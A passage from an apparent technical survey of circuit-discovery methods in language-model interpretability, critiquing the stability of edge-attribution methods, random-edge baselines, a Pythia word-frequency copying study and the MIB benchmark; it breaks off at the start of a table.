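Edges with positive scores help the model with the task, while those with negative scores work against it, such as the edges from the negative name movers in the IOI circuit. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, scored edges with EAP-IG on ten samples of the same task. The score changed sign between samples for 9.1% of edges in GPT-2 small on IOI and 6.5% in Qwen-2.5 on multiple-choice questions. Both figures exclude edges with an average score of almost exactly zero.

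If the ten samples were bootstrap resamples of one dataset, an edge with no true effect would change sign across them with a probability of about 82%. In the other 18% of cases, the sign stays the same because all the resamples share the original dataset's random deviation from zero. Since 9.1% of edges changed sign, at most about one edge in nine would have no true effect under that assumption. Most edges have a consistent sign, although a consistent effect can still be negligible.

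Nikankin and colleagues used this to filter edges before building circuits. They take the mean μ and standard deviation σ of an edge's scores over τ = 10 bootstrap resamples, and keep the edge if the whole interval

μ ± 1.96 σ/√τ

lies beyond a threshold. The interval is too narrow. The standard deviation between bootstrap averages already estimates the standard error, so dividing it by √10 makes the interval about a third of the proper width. With enough resamples it would shrink to nothing, however few prompts the dataset contained. If the threshold were zero, an edge with no true effect would pass more than half the time.

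On validation data, the filter raised the circuits' performance, averaged over circuit sizes, in all six combinations of model and task. But a circuit can score higher on this measure by outperforming the full model. In four of the six combinations, the filter also increased the distance between the circuits' behaviour and the full model's. For Qwen-2.5 on IOI, that distance rose from 0.025 to 0.285. Removing unstable edges can therefore make a circuit better at the task but less like the full model.

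### A different way of adding up gradients

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, attribute part of the instability to EAP-IG's formula. Their method, CEAP, replaces integrated gradients with a quantity called conductance. Let aₖ be an activation at step k of the path between the prompts, and gₖ the gradient there. With K steps, the two scores are

integrated gradients: (a_K − a₀) × (1/K) Σₖ gₖ

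conductance: Σₖ gₖ (aₖ₊₁ − aₖ).

Integrated gradients weight every step equally, while conductance weights each step by how far the activation moved during it. In the earlier example, the output responds only while the activation is below 1. Suppose the activation rises from 0 to 2.4 in the first fifth of the path and then rises slowly to 3, so that it is below 1 for only a twelfth of the path. With very small steps, integrated gradients give 3 × 1/12 = 0.25, while conductance gives the correct answer, 1.

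Wu and colleagues prove that when an output is a sum of separate branches, conductance always ranks the branches in the order of their exact patching effects, whereas integrated gradients may not. Real transformers also combine branches in other ways, so the theorem supports the method but doesn't guarantee that it ranks a whole network's edges correctly.

The stability comparison between CEAP and EAP-IG covered four models and three tasks. It used four subsamples of 1,000 prompts, drawn from about 10,000, and measured the overlap between the six pairs of resulting circuits. CEAP's circuits overlapped about as much as EAP-IG's or more, at similar faithfulness. The results are reported as plots, with no single average gain claimed. Four subsamples give only a rough estimate of stability, because the six pairs reuse the same four circuits.

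### Prompts that use different edges

A better score cannot help if the dataset mixes prompts that the model handles differently. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 agreement prompts in GPT-2 small. The templates fell into two groups, with substantial overlap between circuits in the same group and almost none between circuits from different groups. An average over both groups depends on how many prompts come from each.

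This seems to conflict with the 0.80 average that Méloux and colleagues report for reworded prompts, but they compare circuits averaged over whole datasets, which can hide differences between individual prompts. They also did not reword the agreement prompts.

Wu and colleagues also asked whether models trained to have few non-zero weights would use one circuit for all templates. Circuits for different templates overlapped more as sparsity increased, but on one of the two tasks, overlap between circuits for different tasks rose by a comparable amount. Without the comparison between tasks, the rise across templates would have looked like evidence that the model had merged its circuits.

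Testing a circuit on prompts that were not used to find it gives more direct evidence. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* does this with 32 variants of four tasks, which differ in features such as whether sentences are active or passive, or whether they mention two or three people. For each pair of variants, it tests the EAP-IG circuit found on one using held-out prompts from the other. A circuit fails to transfer if it performs worse than the other variant's own circuit by more than a noise floor, estimated by bootstrapping the test prompts.

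| Outcome | Pairs, out of 136 | Median Jaccard, top 5% of edges |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both circuits transfer | 43 | 0.54 |
| Only one transfers | 86 | 0.55 |
| Neither transfers | 7 | 0.45 |

All three median Jaccard indices are around 20 times the chance level of 0.026, yet they barely distinguish success from failure. Hanna and colleagues had warned that moderate overlap is weak evidence of whether one circuit can perform the same function as another. Testing this therefore requires running the circuit, even when the Jaccard index is well above chance.

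About three quarters of the pairs come from a single task, entity binding, in which the model recalls which object is in which box. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found on questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth. By contrast, all nine pairs from the task of continuing a repeated sequence transferred in both directions. How far a circuit generalises seems to vary greatly between tasks.

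To address this, the paper proposes grouping prompts by their edge scores and finding a circuit for each group. In the seven pairs where neither circuit transferred, this grouping mostly separated the variants, and the resulting circuits showed a clear division of labour in four pairs and a weaker one in a fifth. Circuits from random groups showed a division of labour in two of the seven. For the other 129 pairs, grouping by score was not consistently better than grouping at random.

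### Keeping the edges that recur

Another approach is to let circuits vary and keep only the edges they share. *CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) prunes one graph under B different settings and gives each edge a stability score, the share of the resulting circuits that contain it. The consensus circuit contains the edges with a score of 1. The settings must not produce nested circuits, because the consensus would then be the smallest circuit.

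In Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, the consensus was about 40 times smaller than the union of all the circuits. With nine settings, the individual circuits had an average Jaccard index of about a third, so the choice of threshold alone changed most of the edges. On 20 prompts, Parekh then replaced the consensus nodes' activations with those from a prompt with a different answer. This shifted the output towards that answer by 19.4 on average, compared with 6.8 for random nodes and 1.6 for nodes matched on estimated influence (p = 0.0004). Strangely, the matched nodes did worse than the random ones. The test also can't confirm individual edges, because it replaces the activations of nodes.

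The evidence about edges is weaker. Parekh compared the share of total influence carried by the consensus edges with the share carried by the same number of random edges from the union. In Gemma, the consensus edges carried more influence on 37 of 50 prompts with nine settings, but on only 20 of 50 with five. Parekh also notes that the stability scores have no guaranteed limit on false discoveries. Each score describes one prompt's graph, so it measures sensitivity to the settings and doesn't show whether an edge would remain if the prompt changed.

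Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, apply the same idea to the data. Their method deletes each example with probability q, runs any search on what remains, and repeats this many times. If the search includes an edge in more than a share τ of runs, the edge is in. If it excludes the edge in more than a share τ, the edge is out. Otherwise the method abstains. With high confidence, the decisions it does make would survive any

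r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log q⌋

additions, deletions or substitutions of examples. On GPT-2 small, with EAP-IG as the search, the certified circuits used up to 80% fewer edges at equal or better accuracy.

The guarantee covers only small changes to the dataset. With τ = 0.9 and q = 0.9, each run uses about a tenth of the data, and the guarantee covers r = 4 changed prompts. In a dataset of 1,000 prompts that is 0.4%, whereas a bootstrap resample leaves out more than a third. However, the guarantee holds even for the worst possible choice of four changes, which no number of random resamples can ensure.

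In *Beyond Patching*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) instead average gradients over paraphrases before looking for directions that the prompts share. Their method ranks attention heads and MLP weight matrices, so it does not show whether edges are stable.

### Stable artefacts

A search that ignored the data and always returned the same 100 edges would have a Jaccard index of 1. Real methods can have a milder form of this fault. EAP-IG's score of 0.6 for an edge with an effect of 1 would recur in every sample, and using more prompts would only estimate that wrong value more precisely. The lucky paths through a random network described in the previous section would also recur.

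In a trained model, a circuit can be stable under resampling and still be an artefact of a mixed dataset. In one experiment in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery*, half the prompts were additions and half were entity-binding questions. EAP-IG returned a single circuit for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding. Of its edges, 15% were shared only with the circuit found for addition alone, and 55% only with the one found for entity binding alone. Every large resample would contain both kinds of prompt, so resampling should return much the same circuit each time, even though it combines two mechanisms.

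An unstable edge may still be real. When two edges are redundant, the one the search keeps may depend on the sample, much as it depends on the testing order in ACDC. Méloux and colleagues therefore distinguish instability, which more data may reduce, from non-identifiability, which remains even with unlimited data.

Stability therefore needs its own null distribution, which a researcher could build by repeating the resampling on networks with randomised weights. If circuits from the trained network had a mean Jaccard index of 0.85 and those from randomised networks 0.83, the high overlap would mostly reflect the method and the architecture. Using 100 resamples for the trained network and for each of 20 randomised networks takes 2,100 searches. That is practical with EAP-IG, which needs only a few passes per prompt, but hardly practical with a method that patches edges one at a time.

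## Seventy-five copying circuits compared with random edge sets

Bayat Makou and colleagues combined repeated extraction with a random-edge baseline to test whether a language model uses different circuits to copy rare and common words. Every circuit they extracted beat every random edge set of its size. But the circuits differed from one another, and a comparison with random edges can't show whether two different-looking circuits work differently. Most of the study therefore consists of other tests.

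### Extracting the circuits

Each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten more random words and then the first five again. The model should continue with the target. In the corrupted version, five other words replace the repeated five, so nothing indicates which word to copy. All the words in a prompt come from one of four frequency bands, based on how often words occur in the Pythia models' training text. Rare words tend to be longer and more often contain capitals, so the researchers used only lowercase words and gave every band the same mix of lengths. A fifth condition, the control, draws words from all four bands in proportion to how common the words are.

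The researchers ran ACDC, which deletes edges one at a time, on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They used three independent sets of prompts for each condition, which gave 75 circuits. They chose one deletion threshold per model, using only the control condition, so that tuning could not create differences between the bands. The circuits kept 31% of the edges in the smallest model and 2.8% in the largest. The four larger models got at least 92.9% of prompts right, and each of their circuits kept at least 80% of its model's accuracy. The smallest model got only 30% to 67% right, depending on the band, so its results are harder to interpret.

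### What 100 random sets support

For each circuit, the researchers drew 100 random edge sets of the same size, uniformly from the whole graph. No random set did as well as its circuit, so the formula from the first section gives p = 1/101, or about 0.01, for each circuit. All 75 circuits pass under the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. None would pass under Bonferroni, which requires p-values below 0.00067 and therefore at least 1,499 random sets per circuit.

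This p-value is the same for the best and worst circuits, and it does not fully rule out chance. If 3% of all random sets could match a circuit, 100 draws would still include none of them about 5% of the time.

The researchers also computed z-scores, which can be misleadingly large when nearly all random sets fail, as the first section explained. Suppose a circuit gets 90% of 225 test prompts right, while 99 of its 100 random sets get none right and the other gets one right. The circuit's z-score is about 2,000. It would be about 1,000 if four random sets had each got one prompt right, and undefined if none had. With only one such set, even a circuit with 5% accuracy would have a z-score above 100.

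Bayat Makou and colleagues report that the edges common to all five conditions are 209 to 9,940 times as accurate as random sets of that size. Accuracy can't exceed 1, so a ratio of 9,940 means the random sets were right on about one prompt in 10,000 at most, and a few lucky answers could change the ratio greatly. The difference in accuracy is easier to interpret. The common edges have an average accuracy of 0.12 to 0.62, depending on the model, and the random sets score below 0.001.

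### Different edges, similar accuracy

In the largest model, two circuits from different bands have an average Jaccard index of 0.37, which means they share just over half their edges. Two circuits from the same band have an index of only 0.39. With only one circuit per band, the low overlap between bands could easily be mistaken for evidence of separate mechanisms. Across the five models, the index is 0.013 to 0.032 higher for circuits from the same band than for circuits from different bands. The confidence intervals for these differences exclude zero, so word frequency does affect which edges ACDC keeps, but much less than the choice of prompts does.

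A transfer test runs each circuit on prompts from the other conditions to check whether the edges that differ between circuits matter. In the 410-million-parameter model, average accuracy was 0.96 on a circuit's own condition and 0.95 on the others. In the largest model, it was 0.88 and 0.86. Accuracy fell by no more than about 0.03 in any model, which is far too little for circuits that implement separate mechanisms.

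In the largest model, circuits transfer better from rare words to common words than the reverse, which these averages don't show. Circuits from the two rarer bands get 92.1% of common-word prompts right, while circuits from the two more common bands get only 71.7% of rare-word prompts right. Part of the gap arises because rare-word prompts are harder. The rarer bands' circuits score only 80% and 86% on their own prompts, but the common-word circuits still fall about 11 points below the average of those scores. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to size. The rare-word circuits are larger and contain most of the edges in the common-word circuits, which on this account are incomplete versions of the same mechanism.

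The researchers also sorted edges by how many of the five conditions' circuits contain them. The edges in all five form the universal core, which has an accuracy of only 0.12 on its own in the largest model. They then added each condition's specific edges to the core and calculated

transfer efficiency = average gain on the other conditions / gain on the same condition.

A value near 1 means the edges raise accuracy about equally on every condition. The value was 0.81 in the smallest model and 0.93 to 0.97 in the others. In the largest model, the edges raised accuracy by 0.756 on their own condition and 0.733 on the others, while the same number of random edges raised it by 0.010.

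The high transfer efficiency is weaker evidence than it appears, because the researchers probably added every edge outside the core, including edges that two, three or four conditions share. Shared edges would help several conditions. The researchers define condition-specific edges as those found in only one condition, and they report elsewhere that such edges contribute almost nothing. Yet in all five models the gain from the added edges equals, to within about 0.001, the entire difference in accuracy between the core and the full circuit. This problem does not affect the result for transferring whole circuits.

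Another result is also unaffected by the problem. In the four larger models, the edges found in at least three of the five conditions close at least 99% of the accuracy gap between the core and the full circuit. Removing the edges that make the circuits look most specialised therefore barely reduces accuracy.

### Source-level and edge-level evaluation

The core's low accuracy depends on how strictly the researchers apply the list of edges. Edge-level evaluation uses activations from the clean prompt only on the selected edges. Source-level evaluation uses them on all of a component's outgoing edges if at least one is selected. A first-layer head in the largest model has 392 outgoing edges, so selecting one also restores the other 391. Wang and colleagues' original test of the IOI circuit was similarly permissive because they ablated whole heads.

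The universal core's accuracy is 51% to 99% at source level and 12% to 62% at edge level. The gap is 22 percentage points in the smallest model and 85 in the largest, where a core that gets 12% of prompts right would appear to get about 97% right under source-level evaluation. The largest model's full circuits already average 88% accuracy at edge level, so source-level evaluation could add at most 12 points.

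Source-level evaluation would also inflate the random baseline. A random set containing 2.8% of the largest model's edges will include at least one outgoing edge from about 366 of the 409 components that can send one, and most of the missing components will be in the last few layers. Restoring all the outgoing edges of those 366 would bring back more than 98% of the graph. The random set would then probably perform almost as well as the full model, so even a circuit with near-perfect source-level accuracy might not beat it.

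### Swapping activations between bands

Bayat Makou and colleagues used interchange interventions on the full model to test whether it represents rare and common words in the same format. They ran the model on a prompt from one frequency band and replaced the residual stream at the final position with its value on a prompt from another band. In the four larger models, the output then matched the second prompt's target at least 94% of the time. Success rates for swaps between bands and swaps within a band differed by at most 0.004. The researchers conclude that the representations are causally interchangeable.

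The evidence for this is weaker than it appears from the numbers. The researchers used the layer at which the swap worked best, which was the last layer in three of the five models. Only a final normalisation and the conversion to logits follow that layer, so replacing the whole vector there must give the second prompt's answer, however differently the earlier layers processed the two bands. In the two largest models, two layers follow the swap, so the result shows that those layers can use a vector from either band, but not that the model computed both vectors in the same way.

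The bands do differ in how early the model's predictions settle. The researchers used the logit lens, which converts the residual stream at each layer into a prediction. Predictions settled 61% to 72% of the way through the model for common words and 78% to 90% for rare ones. The extracted circuits reproduced this delay, but its cause remains unclear.

### Whether the tests could have found a difference

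As a positive control, the researchers trained ten small transformers on a task with two known rules. Depending on a cue at the start of the prompt, the model must either copy the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the query, or ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table. Seven models learned both rules. In six of them, disabling the attention heads after the first layer impaired copying but preserved the memorised answers, while disabling the MLPs in the same layers did the reverse.

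The researchers then ran their usual procedure on those six models. Circuits for the two rules had a Jaccard index of 0.21, compared with 0.79 for repeated extractions of the same rule. Transfer efficiency between the rules was −0.06, so the edges specific to one rule did not help with the other. This is good evidence that the procedure can detect two separate mechanisms. But they kept only models with a clean split between attention and MLPs, so the control doesn't show that the procedure would detect a subtler difference, such as one extra head for rare words.

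The power analysis estimates how small a difference the test could reliably detect. For each of a model's 15 circuits, it compares the circuit's accuracy on prompts from its own condition with the average accuracy of circuits from other conditions on the same prompts. The standard deviation of these differences ranges from 0.019 to 0.039 across models. A one-sided test at the 0.05 level has 80% power when the true difference is about 2.5 standard errors, which is 2.5 × 0.019/√15 ≈ 0.012 for the model with the smallest standard deviation and 2.5 × 0.039/√15 ≈ 0.025 for the model with the largest. The published thresholds, 0.013 and 0.026, are slightly higher. The calculation treats the 15 comparisons as independent, although they come from only three draws and share circuits, so the researchers call it nominal.

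Bayat Makou and colleagues found an advantage of about this size. Circuits did better on their own condition by 0.016 to 0.029, with p-values of at most 0.028 in all five models. The researchers attribute this to resampling ablation because the advantage vanishes when they ablate with zeros. But zero ablation leaves the three largest models with almost no accuracy, so an advantage could hardly show up there. The 160-million-parameter model is more informative because the added edges still raise its accuracy by 0.127, both on their own condition and on the others.

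With mean ablation, the advantage was not significant in any model, but the estimates in the three largest rose to between 0.05 and 0.07. A small real advantage for a circuit's own condition is therefore still possible, although it would be far smaller than the difference between the two rules in the positive control.

### Effect sizes for edge stability

Of the edges ACDC found in only one condition, 87% to 93% appeared in just one of that condition's three draws, and about 1% appeared in all three. Of the universal edges, 57% to 82% appeared in all three. If the model needed special edges for rare words, ACDC should find them whenever it searches with rare words.

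The study reports two effect sizes for this contrast. Cramér's V measures the association between two sets of categories, in this case an edge's type (universal or condition-specific) and the number of draws that contain it. With only two types,

V = √(χ²/n),

where n is the number of edges and χ² measures how far the counts depart from what independence would predict. V is 0 if the two are unrelated and 1 if the number of draws always reveals the type. The reported values are 0.53 to 0.58.

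The rank-biserial correlation r also uses the order of the categories. It is the probability that a random universal edge appears in more draws than a random condition-specific edge, minus the probability that it appears in fewer. The reported values are 0.91 to 0.93, so the universal edge is almost always more stable. These values don't match the percentages above, which give an r of about 0.76 in the largest model and at most 0.89 in any model. The researchers may have calculated r separately within each condition, where 93% to 98% of universal edges recur in all three draws.

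The way the researchers sorted the edges also partly explains why both effect sizes are large. Suppose ACDC selects one edge 95% of the time and another 20% of the time, regardless of word frequency. The first has a 77% chance of appearing in all five conditions, and the second a 0.03% chance. Sorting edges by the number of conditions they appear in therefore separates reliable edges from unreliable ones, and the reliable ones will also recur across draws. The low recurrence of condition-specific edges is more informative, because edges needed for a particular band should have recurred within that band.

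### Replication on subject–verb agreement

The researchers repeated the extraction and transfer tests on prompts such as "The curtains near the scaffold", which the model should continue with "are", not "is". They could match word lengths in only three of the bands. Circuits from different bands overlapped about as much as circuits extracted repeatedly from the same band. Transfer efficiency ranged from 0.94 to 0.99. The edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered essentially all of the circuits' accuracy.

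The test for an advantage on a circuit's own band used every possible rearrangement of the three band labels within each of the three draws, giving 6³ = 216 arrangements. After correction, the advantage was significant only in the 410-million-parameter model, where it was 0.019. The uncorrected p-value for that model was 1/216, the smallest this test can give, so with only three draws the test could easily have missed smaller advantages.

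Unlike in the copying task, rare-word circuits were not consistently larger, and in four of the five models, common-word circuits transferred better to rare words than rare-word circuits did to common words. The earlier asymmetry therefore seems specific to the copying circuits. The replication did not include the interchange interventions or the source-level comparison.

### Random edges in other studies

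*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* also compares circuits with random edges. Its prompts include "The bridge was inspected by the", which should lead to a person, and "The bridge was flooded by the", which should lead to something inanimate. The score is the average logit of at least 400 nouns for people minus the average for a similar number of inanimate nouns. The researchers ranked edges with EAP-IG and enlarged each circuit until its faithfulness reached 85%.

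| Model | Lead over random edges at that size, in percentage points |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-2 small | 87.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 93.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 87.9 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 85.6 |

Random edges recover almost nothing, so the size of these leads mostly reflects the stopping rule. A circuit stopped at 85% will lead by about 85 points, and one stopped at 70% by about 70. The number of edges needed is more informative about the models. Qwen needs only 1.74% of its edges to reach 85%, while the other three need 7% to 13%.

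Random edge sets don't always score near zero. In *Query Circuits* they scored 0.1 to 0.2, so a small circuit that scores 0.2 might be no better than chance. If random sets score 0.15, a circuit that scores 0.6 is (0.6 − 0.15)/(1 − 0.15), or 53%, of the way from chance to a perfect score. If random sets scored zero, it would be 60% of the way.

Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, use a random baseline to judge whether two models share a circuit. They trained transformers to predict the next step in simple logical proofs, some with dense weights and others with a fixed share of the weights held at zero. When they compared groups of connections, the overlap between models was low and sometimes close to that of random groups drawn by score-weighted sampling. This baseline should be harder to beat than uniform draws because it favours high-scoring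 connections.

Comparing each model's ten highest-scoring attention heads instead gave a high overlap, but breaking ties between equal scores at random reduced it sharply. If the same 100 heads tie for first place in both models, software that always takes the first ten in the list will report perfect overlap. With random tie-breaking, the two sets of ten will share one head on average.

Sheng and Fu also found a structural difference that affected behaviour. In a sparse model, they disabled the components that appeared in the circuit for multi-rule proofs but not in the circuits for the corresponding single rules. Accuracy fell on multi-rule proofs but largely held up on single-rule ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues looked for a similarly selective effect between frequency bands and found at most a very small one.

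### Matching on more than size

A uniform random set is matched to the circuit only in its number of edges. In the largest Pythia model, edges into the output node make up 0.5% of the graph but about 7% of the copying circuits. A typical circuit of 2,280 edges therefore has about 160 of them, while a random set of that size has about 12. MLP edges make up about 31% of the circuits but only 6% of the graph. A random set may fail because so few of its edges reach the output, so beating it doesn't show that the circuit has the right edges within each layer.

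A stricter null would match the random sets to the circuit by layer, as *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* did for heads, and also by component type. The researcher would group the circuit's edges by the layers they connect and by whether each end is a head, an MLP, the input or the output. Each random set would then have as many edges from each group as the circuit does.

Some of the groups used for matching are very small, which limits the test. Only one edge runs from the first MLP to the output. If the circuit contains that edge, every matched set will too, so the test can't assess it. By contrast, 256 edges run from the heads in one layer of the largest Pythia model to the heads in any given later layer, which leaves plenty of alternatives. Matching by layer also means the test doesn't measure whether the search found the right layers, so the test suits claims about particular edges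 better than claims about where in the model a task takes place.

Even matched random sets are chosen without a search. Bayat Makou and colleagues also used a search method, EAP-IG, to select the same number of edges for the same task. In the four larger models, these sets had a Jaccard index of 0.28 to 0.42 with the ACDC circuits, far above chance, but an accuracy of only 0.02 to 0.15, compared with 0.88 to 0.96 for ACDC. Outperforming the EAP-IG sets is more impressive than outperforming uniformly drawn ones, but the comparison still gives ACDC an advantage because the researchers took the highest-scoring EAP-IG edges whether or not they connected to one another.

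## Circuits with a known answer

Nobody knows which edges are correct for an ordinary trained model, so showing that a circuit outperforms other edge sets, even those from a rival search method, can't show which of its edges are right. Some researchers therefore build transformers around a circuit they chose in advance and check whether a discovery method finds it.

### Building the answer in

Tracr, the compiler that produced two of the circuits Shi and colleagues tested, turns a program into a transformer. The program is written in a small language whose operations match what a transformer can do. Operations that work on each position separately become MLP layers, and operations that gather information from other positions become attention heads. Each variable in the program gets its own directions in the residual stream.

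For example, one program computes the proportion of tokens so far that are x. An MLP layer writes 1 at every x and 0 at every other token. An attention head in the next layer attends equally to all positions up to the current one, so it averages the MLP's outputs. On "a x x b", the MLP writes 0, 1, 1, 0 and the head outputs 0, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2. The correct circuit runs from the tokens to that MLP, then to that head, then to the output, and the other components do nothing.

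Trained networks look nothing like this. InterpBench, a collection of small transformers published in 2024, gets closer by using gradient descent to train a chosen circuit into each one. Each network is trained to give the right answers and to respond correctly to interchange interventions, which are normally used for testing. Replacing the activation of a component in the circuit with its value on another input must change the output as the causal model predicts, while doing the same to a component outside the circuit must leave the output unchanged.

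This training constrains whole components, so the answer is less certain for edges. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, ran into this problem when they converted InterpBench circuits into sets of edges. Keeping only the listed edges could drop signals that the circuit's components normally send, so they kept every outgoing edge of each listed component. In one model, this increased the number of edges from 30 to 587. If the network uses one of the extra 557 edges, a method that correctly selects it would still be marked wrong against the original list.

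### Wrong edges and missing edges

When the correct edges are known, the false-positive rate is the share of wrong edges that a method includes, and the false-negative rate is the share of correct edges that it leaves out. Suppose a network has 1,000 edges, of which 50 are correct, and a method returns 60 edges, including 45 of the correct ones. Its false-negative rate is 5/50, or 10%. Its false-positive rate is only 15/950, or 1.6%, even though a quarter of the edges it returns are wrong.

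A random baseline can't provide any of these figures. Sixty random edges would include three correct ones on average, so a circuit with 20 correct edges would probably beat them as easily as one with 45.

Geng and colleagues show how much such errors affect a circuit's behaviour. They replaced some of a reference circuit's edges with the same number of edges from outside it, so for each wrong edge added, a correct one was missing. They then measured how often the altered circuit gave the same answer as the full model on new prompts, with resampled activations on all edges outside it.

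| Share of edges replaced | InterpBench task 97 | InterpBench task 111 | IOI in GPT-2 small |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100.0% | 97.3% | 99.0% |
| 5% | 74.7% | 95.1% | 94.7% |
| 20% | 29.1% | 92.5% | 66.2% |
| 75% | 7.9% | 90.2% | 47.7% |

On task 97, a few wrong edges greatly reduce agreement with the model, so a circuit that always agrees probably contains the important edges. On task 111, a circuit with three quarters of its edges wrong still agrees 90% of the time, so high agreement is weak evidence that a circuit's edges are right. The reference for IOI is the published circuit, which may contain errors.

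### Ranking discovery methods

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which compares methods on shared tasks. Its circuit track covers four language models, from GPT-2 small to the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The tasks are IOI, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions. The right circuits for these models are unknown, so the track also includes one InterpBench model, whose circuit is known.

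For the language models, MIB evaluates circuits at nine sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the graph. The faithfulness of a circuit C is

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)),

where m is the logit difference between the right answer and the corrupted prompt's answer, N is the full model and ∅ is the empty circuit. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve of faithfulness against size. The circuit–model distance (CMD) is the area between that curve and 1. CPR rewards circuits for doing the task well, even better than the model does. CMD rewards matching the model, and its best value is 0.

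The two scores favour different circuits. For IOI in Gemma-2, EAP-IG has a CPR of 3.20 and a CMD of 0.04. One series of circuits could not produce both scores, because a series whose faithfulness averages 3.20 has an average distance from 1 of at least 2.20. The CPR circuits were presumably built from edges that help with the task, and the CMD circuits from edges with large effects in either direction.

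On the InterpBench model, MIB instead reports the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct edge scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) lists these scores for earlier methods and for random selection.

| Method | AUROC, known circuit | CMD, IOI in GPT-2 small | CMD, IOI in Qwen-2.5 |
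| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random selection | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| EAP with mean activations | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| EAP with corrupted prompts | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| EAP-IG, blending inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| EAP-IG, blending activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

If straight lines join the points on the curve, circuits that recover nothing at any size up to half the graph have a CMD of about 0.75. Random selection scores between 0.68 and 0.75 on every task, so even a random half of the edges recovers little or nothing. By the same calculation, circuits that recover nothing have a CPR of about 0.25. The published CPR scores don't include random selection, so it is easy to overlook that one node-level method's score of 0.26 on IOI and the science questions in Llama 3.1 is barely above that level.

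The area also depends mostly on large circuits. If a method's circuits recovered nothing with 1% of the edges and everything with 2% or more, its CMD would be about 0.014, better than the best published score for IOI in GPT-2 small, 0.02. Since 1% of that graph is about 325 edges, CMD barely depends on the quality of circuits small enough for a person to read.

The methods rank differently by AUROC. EAP with mean activations finds the known edges better than EAP-IG with blended inputs, but has a far worse CMD. This could be partly because MIB patches with corrupted prompts when it computes CMD, which favours methods that score edges the same way. The AUROC scores also come from a single network, and random selection scored 0.44 instead of the expected 0.5, which suggests that luck can move the score by about 0.06. The order of the four methods is therefore uncertain, although all four clearly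 beat random selection.

Even the best AUROC, 0.81, allows many errors. Suppose the scores of right and wrong edges follow bell curves of equal width. A cut-off that keeps half the right edges would also keep about 11% of the wrong ones. In the network with 1,000 edges, the circuit would contain 25 right edges and about 100 wrong ones.

In Mueller and colleagues' original comparison, attribution with integrated gradients beat plain attribution and most other methods, and edge-level circuits beat node-level ones. A method that learns which edges to keep also did well. Three teams then submitted eight new methods to the 2025 shared task, where final submissions were scored on hidden test prompts. Nikankin and colleagues' method, which filters out edges with unstable signs, had especially strong CMD scores. Mondorf and colleagues' ensemble, which averages the edge scores of four methods, led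 on CPR, scoring 2.43 for IOI in GPT-2 small compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG.

A CPR of 2.43 means that, averaged over circuit sizes, the ensemble's circuits separate the two answers more than twice as strongly as the full model does. The published results don't include an AUROC for any of the new methods, so it is unknown whether the ensemble's circuits contain more of the right edges. The leaderboard stayed open to new entries after the shared task.

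### Finding variables instead of edges

MIB's other track tests claims about what a site in the network represents. A submission specifies a site and a variable, such as the carried 1 in addition. It also includes a featurizer, a function that gives the activations new coordinates, and specifies which of those coordinates hold the variable. MIB scores the submission by IIA.

Mueller and colleagues report that DAS generally did best. Learning which raw dimensions or principal components to swap also worked well. Sparse autoencoders, which learn to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, did no better than raw dimensions, except on the variable for a city's continent in Gemma-2. The autoencoders' results also varied widely, sometimes approaching the best methods and sometimes the worst.

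DAS leads partly because it trains on interchange interventions for the variable being scored, whereas a sparse autoencoder learns its directions without any information about which variable will be scored. The autoencoders' tie with raw dimensions counts against them more than DAS's lead does, because raw dimensions require no training.

This track has no counterpart to the InterpBench model, so the objections in earlier sections apply to a high IIA here. In the shared task, one team improved the scores with low-dimensional and non-linear featurizers. These gains need to be checked on untrained networks, because Sutter and colleagues aligned untrained Pythia models perfectly using non-linear maps. The hidden IOI test uses names and objects that are not in the public data, so memorised names are unlikely to explain a high score on that task.

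### Whether the more faithful circuit is the better one

When a search returns several circuits, researchers normally choose the most faithful one. Geng and colleagues tested whether this method picks the circuit that best reproduces the model's behaviour. They used ten InterpBench tasks, whose circuits have 72 to 587 edges after conversion, and four tasks with published circuits in ordinary trained models: IOI, greater-than, docstring and acronym completion.

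They scored each circuit S twice. Its faithfulness under ablation a is

F(S, a) = −(average KL divergence of the circuit's predictions from the model's),

computed on 100 validation prompts. Its held-out behaviour Q(S) is the share of answers on 100 other prompts that match the full model's, including the model's mistakes. For greater-than, Q is the share of answers that are valid later years. Q always uses resampling, with activations from three other prompts in turn, whatever ablation F uses.

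The score misranks a better circuit B and a worse circuit W if

Q(B) > Q(W) but F(W, a) > F(B, a).

The misranking rate is the number of such pairs divided by all pairs, including ties. The loss is Q(B) − Q(W).

Geng and colleagues ran EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and Edge-SP, which learns an edge mask by gradient descent, with 30 seeds per task. This gave 1,680 circuits. They cut each to exactly the size of the task's reference circuit and compared only circuits from the same task and method. (For acronyms, they counted heads instead of edges.)

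| Method | Ordinary models: resampling | Mean | Zero | InterpBench: resampling | Mean | Zero |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
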